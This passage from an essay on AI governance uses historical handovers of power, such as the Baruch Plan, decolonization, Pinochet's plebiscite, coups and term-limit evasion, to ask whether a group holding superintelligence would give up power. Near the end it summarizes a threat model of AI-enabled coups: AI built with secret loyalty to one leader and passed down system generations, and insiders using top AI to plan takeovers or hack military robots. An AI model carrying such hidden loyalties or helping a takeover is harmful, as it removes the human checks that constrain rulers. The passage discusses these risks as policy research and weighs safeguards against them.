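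It seems most likely that sincere advisers started the plan and more cynical officials finished it. Even in the sincere version, the United States would have surrendered its bombs only in the last stage, which never came, so nobody knows whether it would have given them up. Bush and Conant also expected the American monopoly to lose its value within a few years. A project that expected its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to bargain.

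There was also no institution yet to receive the bombs. The proposed authority would have belonged to the United Nations, where America could usually count on a majority, and Bostrom thinks Stalin rejected the plan because he expected others to outvote him. Handing power to such a body would have constrained America, but less than one might expect from international control.

### What writers on AI take from the plan

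Zaidi and Dafoe, who wrote their study to inform AI policy, conclude that a frightening technology can make radical proposals respectable, even to people who normally think in terms of national power. Support for these proposals can be brief and cynical, and secrecy and domestic politics can weaken it. They caution that this is a single case and that AI differs in important ways. Private companies lead its development, outsiders would find it harder to verify what a country is doing, and there may be no event like Hiroshima to learn from beforehand. More nuclear weapons also add little once a country can reliably retaliate, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful.

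In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that researchers mostly treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. Boudreaux and colleagues, for example, argue that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They contrast the plan with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they think became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. Emery-Xu and colleagues are more hopeful and revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control for new technologies. Hatz concludes that the analogy can still be useful where AI and nuclear weapons differ, because researchers can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

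If Boudreaux et al. are right that agreement needs mutual vulnerability, a superintelligence that could disarm every rival would remove the condition that made the later treaty possible. The leader would then have to make a promise that others could not enforce.

### Making restraint believable

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not use a decisive advantage from AI to threaten their survival. They worry that a frightened rival might otherwise start a preventive war. This would reverse the situation of the 1940s, because the weaker side would be the likely attacker. They are unsure whether AI could ever give a country such an advantage, but a rival that believed it could might still go to war.

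Incentives that bind a country today may mean little once it is far more powerful, and its intentions may change with its leaders. Truman, for example, hated the bomb, but NSC-30 left the decision to use it to whoever was president.

Spending money to show good intentions would not help. Suppose an aggressive country would gain *G* by crushing its rivals and has already spent *S* to look peaceful. It gets *G* − *S* if it attacks and −*S* if it does not, so *S* has no effect on the choice. A deposit *D* that the country loses only if it attacks is more useful, because attacking then brings *G* − *D*, and the country does better by keeping its promise whenever *D* is larger than *G*. But *G* could be enormous, and superintelligence might make the country so rich that today's largest deposits would look trivial.

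Patell and Guest suggest keeping many of America's AI chips abroad, where Americans could use them remotely but the host country could seize or destroy them if America attacked. An aggressive America might take the chips back by force, so the host would have to destroy them quickly. The Acheson-Lilienthal panel similarly proposed spreading atomic plants across several countries.

A stronger measure would be to build AI that would refuse to help crush other countries, even if its operators ordered it to. Nobody yet knows how to make such refusals reliable, or how a country could prove to a rival that it has no secret AI that would obey such orders. Patell and Guest think that several weaker measures together might still be enough, because a rival that doubts America's ability or desire to dominate it needs less reassurance.

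Most of these measures would leave the government in control of its AI and only limit what it did abroad. Giving Congress more authority over first strikes and covert action would come closer to handing over power, since Congress could overrule the president. The law would need careful drafting. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but Patell and Guest point out that an attack with AI weapons might do neither.

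## Decolonization, coups and rulers who entrench themselves

On 4 July 1946, the United States gave up the Philippines, which it had taken from Spain in 1898. Over the next three decades, the European empires gave up most of their colonies. An imperial government came closer to decisive power than George Washington ever did, because its colonial subjects could seldom vote it out or defeat its army. Some of these governments withdrew on a timetable, while others fought for years to keep their colonies.

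### The Philippines and Algeria

America conquered the Philippines in a war that killed about 20,000 Filipino fighters and perhaps 200,000 civilians, many of them through hunger and disease. In 1916 Congress promised independence once the islands had a stable government, but it set no date. Under the Tydings–McDuffie Act of 1934, Filipinos would write a constitution and govern themselves for ten years while the United States controlled foreign policy, and independence would follow on the next 4 July. America could easily have used the Japanese occupation during the Second World War as an excuse for delay, but it kept to the date.

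The United States agreed to Philippine independence partly out of conviction, since many Americans had opposed annexing the islands. The timing owed more to the Depression. American farmers wanted protection from Philippine sugar and coconut oil, and unions wanted to keep out Filipino workers. The independence act limited Filipino immigration to 50 people a year. Many military officers also doubted that America could defend the islands against Japan.

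The United States therefore gave up little by leaving, and it kept some of the benefits of staying. A 1946 trade agreement gave Americans the same rights as Filipinos to exploit the country's natural resources, and a 1947 agreement gave the American military the use of bases for 99 years. But the Philippines could eventually overrule the United States. In 1991 the Philippine Senate rejected a new bases treaty, and the last American forces left a year later.

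The ten-year transition resembles Forethought's proposal for an interim charter. Congress could have repealed the act at any time before 1946, but by then Filipinos had their own president, legislature and army, so breaking the promise would have meant ruling them against their will.

Algeria was legally part of France. About a million European settlers lived there among more than eight million Muslims, who had far less political power. After the National Liberation Front began an uprising in November 1954, France sent some 400,000 soldiers, and hundreds of thousands of Algerians died in more than seven years of war. In May 1958 settlers and officers in Algiers, afraid that the French government would negotiate, rebelled and helped bring Charles de Gaulle back to power. They expected him to keep Algeria, but he offered Algerians self-determination the next year and accepted their independence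 in 1962.

France gave up Algeria mainly because of resistance and cost. French troops had broken up most of the rebel units inside Algeria by 1960, but they could not make Algerians accept French rule, and in 1961 de Gaulle told reporters that Algeria cost France more than it brought in. France also faced criticism at the United Nations and pressure from Washington. It had tested its first atomic bomb in the Algerian Sahara in 1960, but the bomb did not help it govern Algeria.

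De Gaulle could give up Algeria only because soldiers obeyed him. In April 1961 four retired generals seized Algiers to stop him. He broadcast an order to disobey them. Many conscripts heard it on transistor radios and refused to join the revolt, which collapsed within days.

Goldsmith and He (2008), in *Letting go without a fight*, studied conflicts between empires and their colonies from 1900 to 1994. They found that democratic empires were significantly less likely than others to go to war with a colony on its way to independence. Institutional limits on the executive seem to explain most of the difference, more than mass politics or electoral competition. The American departure from the Philippines fits this explanation well, since Congress set the date of independence by law. France was a democracy and fought anyway, although its parliament had loosened the limits on the government in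 1956 by voting it special powers in Algeria.

Goldsmith and He also found that war was more likely when a colony's strength approached the empire's, and less likely when the empire was in decline. A group with superintelligence would be so much stronger than everyone else that it might face no war. That peace would be poor evidence of the group's goodwill, because people who have no chance of winning may not fight.

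Writers on AI rarely cite decolonization and far more often cite conquest, especially by Cortés and Pizarro, who brought down large empires with a few hundred Spaniards and many local allies. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) considers an unlikely but catastrophic future in which AI makes most people economically useless. He calls the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism its closest precedent. The colonial empires eventually withdrew, as optimists could point out, but mostly when ruling became expensive or unprofitable, and a superintelligence could make ruling cheap.

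### Pinochet loses a vote

Chile's military dictatorship ended on schedule and under its own constitution, which makes its end look like a voluntary handover. It began on 11 September 1973, when the armed forces and national police overthrew the elected president, Salvador Allende. General Augusto Pinochet had commanded the army for less than three weeks, and the coup needed the other services. He first shared power with their commanders in a four-man junta, then became president in 1974. In 1978 he removed the air force commander, Gustavo Leigh, who had opposed him, but he needed the other two commanders' support. The junta kept the power to make laws.

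In September 1980 Pinochet's government held a referendum on a new constitution, with no electoral register and little freedom to campaign against it. According to the official count, 67 percent approved. The constitution gave Pinochet eight more years as president. The commanders would then name a single candidate for the next eight, and voters could only accept or reject that candidate. If they rejected him, Pinochet would stay for about another year while the country held open elections. The constitution entrenched Pinochet, but it also fixed a date on which he would need the commanders' backing and a majority of the vote to remain president.

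The commanders chose Pinochet, and he was certain he would win. *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman 2020) reports that Pinochet's team had watched the Philippine dictator Ferdinand Marcos fall after a fraudulent election in 1986 and decided that their best defence was to make fraud impossible. On 5 October 1988 Pinochet lost by about 56 to 44 percent. Treisman's account for general readers, *Democracy by Mistake* in Asterisk, describes him berating his colleagues as traitors and liars.

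Other members of Chile's junta later said that Pinochet demanded a state of emergency on the night of the 1988 plebiscite and that they refused, blaming him for the crisis. They had an obvious interest in saying so. But the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, had told reporters on his way into the meeting that the opposition had won, which made the result much harder to deny.

Pinochet spent the following months negotiating protections for the military. Patricio Aylwin won the December 1989 presidential election and took office in March 1990, but he could not dismiss Pinochet, who commanded the army until 1998 and then became a senator for life. A 1978 amnesty protected soldiers from prosecution for many of the regime's early crimes, and unelected senators helped the right to block reforms. The new democracy lasted, but it did not gain full authority over the army until 2005, when Chile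 abolished the unelected senators' seats and restored the president's power to dismiss the commanders.

### How often rulers mean to give up power

Pinochet's miscalculation was typical, according to the political scientist Treisman, who examined 270 episodes of democratization between 1800 and 2015. He used eight definitions of democratization and more than 2,000 sources. He summarized each episode, then judged whether a mistake by those in power had probably helped bring about democracy. He counted an action as a mistake if another feasible one would have served the ruler's aims better.

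Averaged over the eight definitions, rulers' mistakes helped bring about democracy in 74 percent of cases. Rulers chose democracy deliberately in 23 percent, and in the remaining 3 percent they were overthrown without having made any clear mistake. Of the rulers who made mistakes, some overestimated their popularity, as Pinochet did. Others started wars they lost, as Argentina's General Galtieri did over the Falklands, or made concessions whose effects they could not control, as Mikhail Gorbachev did.

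Mistakes are easy to see in hindsight, but a research assistant who recoded 14 of the cases agreed closely with Treisman. Two thirds of the rulers who blundered did so at least twice, so the result does not depend on any single judgement. His figures show that when democracy came, the people in charge had usually been trying to prevent it. But he studied only countries that became more democratic, so we cannot infer from his figures how often a dictator's mistakes lead to democracy.

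Even among rulers who deliberately gave up power, few did so without pressure. Some acted under foreign occupation or international pressure. Asterisk cites F. W. de Klerk's surrender of apartheid in South Africa as a deliberate choice, though fear of unrest was a powerful motive. De Klerk deserves credit for his foresight, but he was giving up a system he expected to become increasingly hard to keep.

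### Coup leaders who hold elections

Many people who seized power by force have given it back since the Cold War. In *Electoral Reversals* (2011), Goemans and Marinov studied 210 successful coups between 1960 and 2004. Competitive elections followed within five years of 25 percent of the coups up to 1990 and 74 percent of the later ones. The Monkey Cage's *Coups and Democracy* (2012), citing a revised draft, put the later figure at two thirds. The published article, Marinov and Goemans's *Coups and Democracy* (2013), confirms that the pattern reversed.

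They attribute this to Western aid. After the Soviet Union collapsed, poor countries had few alternatives to that aid, and Western governments began to withhold it from coup leaders who did not hold elections. The countries that relied most on this aid were the first to hold elections after a coup.

Goemans and Marinov model a coup leader's choice between trying to stay in power and calling an election. If he tries to stay, he succeeds with probability *β*. Success is worth 1 to him and failure 0. If he calls an election, he gets *t*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much he likes the policies voters would choose. He tries to stay whenever *β* is at least as large as *t*. Losing aid leaves him unable to pay his troops, which lowers *β* and makes an election more attractive.

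An obedient superintelligence would push *β* towards 1. The leader would then hold an election only if he expected voters to give him almost everything he wanted, or if he valued democracy for its own sake, a motive the model leaves out.

Oxford University Press (2016) accepted on its blog that the threat of losing aid helps to explain these elections, but argued that scholars had overstated the link between coups and democracy. Four political scientists tested the link the same year. They left out coups against democracies, because a country gains nothing by soon restoring the democracy its army has just overthrown. Between 1950 and 1989, 14 percent of successful coups against dictatorships led to democracy within two years, compared with 40 percent between 1990 and 2015. New dictatorships followed 56 percent of the coups in the earlier period and 50 percent in the later one. After allowing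 for differences between regimes, the researchers found no statistically significant link between coups and democratization, but found that coups made a new dictatorship more likely.

The two sets of results are compatible, because an election within five years is a much easier standard to meet than democracy within two. Both suggest that coup leaders gave up power more often after the Cold War. The most likely reason is that they needed something from governments that wanted elections.

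### Outstaying a term limit

Elected presidents who reach a term limit are a fairer test than generals, because the law already requires them to leave. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) traced the strategies of 234 incumbents in 106 countries from 2000 onwards. About a third of those who reached the end of their permitted time in office tried to stay, rising to about half outside the strongest democracies.

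None of the presidents who tried to evade term limits openly ignored the constitution. Two thirds tried to amend it. Others wrote a new constitution and claimed that it reset the count of their terms, asked friendly judges to reinterpret the limit, postponed elections or installed a successor they hoped to control. Vladimir Putin installed Dmitry Medvedev in 2008, but two thirds of the presidents who tried to rule through a successor failed.

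About a third of attempts failed, usually because of widespread popular resistance. In Burkina Faso, protesters set fire to the parliament. Versteeg and colleagues found only one court, Colombia's, that had halted a president's attempt, while courts helped in 30 percent of the successful ones.

Most presidents in the survey made no attempt to stay in power, which is the most encouraging finding in any of these studies. Some surely believed in the rules, but others may have been deterred by the protests they expected, and the survey cannot separate the two groups.

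These pressures combined in Niger. President Mamadou Tandja won a fair election in 1999, but in 2009 he dissolved parliament and held a referendum to extend his rule. The constitutional court tried to stop him and failed. Soldiers arrested him in February 2010, and their leader, General Salou Djibo, held the elections he had promised. Djibo first secured immunity for himself and his fellow plotters (Goemans, 2014, *A coup for democracy?*). Niger's army seized power again in 2023. This time its leader turned to a different patron, Russia, and so had less incentive to hold elections. In 2025 he was sworn in for five years without one.

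### Does insecurity make rulers cling to power?

Djibo's immunity and Pinochet's amnesty fit the common idea that rulers hold on to power because they fear what will happen to them if they leave. The idea matters here because Herd expects secure power to make rulers better. Debs and Goemans tested a related claim in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010). In their model, leaders offer more concessions to avoid a war when the outcome matters less to their hold on office and when losing office would bring milder punishment. They report that the model predicts which kinds of dictatorship get involved in wars.

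This evidence is indirect, because making concessions to a foreign enemy is different from stepping down, but it supports the first half of Herd's argument, that frightened rulers behave worse. Safety after leaving office, which Djibo hoped for, makes it easier for a ruler to leave. But a loyal superintelligence would most directly keep him safe as long as he stays, which gives him no reason to go and may make leaving look like the only real risk he faces.

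A superintelligence could perhaps protect a retired ruler too, but if his successors could not override that protection, he would still hold some of the power he claimed to have given up. Pinochet had this kind of protection while he commanded the army, and his position constrained Chile's elected presidents.

### Rulers who need nobody

In each of these cases, somebody could refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how AI might change that. Past coups have sometimes needed only a few battalions, but the plotters had to keep the rest of the army from intervening.

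Forethought describes three ways in which AI could remove these limits:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- The chief executive of an AI company could have its AI workers build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation of systems. Each generation could pass the loyalty on until it reached systems that control military robots.
- A few insiders could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack the robots an army already has.

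Strikes would achieve little against rulers whose machines did the work. All this requires AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, and the first two routes also require governments and armies to rely on it. Forethought expects people to press for AI that follows the law, so it does not expect AI to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default. But it worries that governments will cut corners. For example, a country that feared war might rush to deploy robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first.

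Carvalho applies similar reasoning to the economy. If elites no longer needed other people's work or military service, they would have less reason to pay for public education or to support democratic institutions. He compares this to the fate of the samurai, who lost their place in Japanese society once conscripted peasants with rifles could defeat them.

The outcome in Chile would change most if the ruler had such machines. Pinochet could have declared his emergency without asking the other commanders. A good forecast might have persuaded him never to risk a fair vote, and the same is true of many rulers in Treisman's study. If mistakes led to democracy in three quarters of cases, better advice would prevent the most common kind of transition. De Klerk would have had less to fear from unrest, coup leaders could have done without foreign aid, and presidents who wanted another term could have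 ignored the crowds.

With robot soldiers, France could have stayed in Algeria without conscripts and at a much lower cost. Their effect on the generals' revolt is harder to judge. A broadcast would not have changed the robots' behavior, so the outcome would have depended on whether de Gaulle or the generals controlled them.

The Philippines is the least clear case. An America run by AI might not have cared about competition from cheap Filipino sugar or labour, which would have removed some of the pressure to leave. It would also have gained less from keeping the colony, though land, minerals and military bases would still have been valuable. Americans kept access to all three after independence in 1946.

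Forethought's remedies would restore some of the dependence on other people that AI removes. It recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from controlling enough of it to stage a coup. It also recommends that developers train their systems to refuse to help with coups, test them for secret loyalties and share their capabilities with several independent groups. As Forethought admits, a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, so they have to be in place before AI can give meaningful help with a coup. Until then, a leader who wants to remove them still needs the cooperation of engineers, officers and officials.
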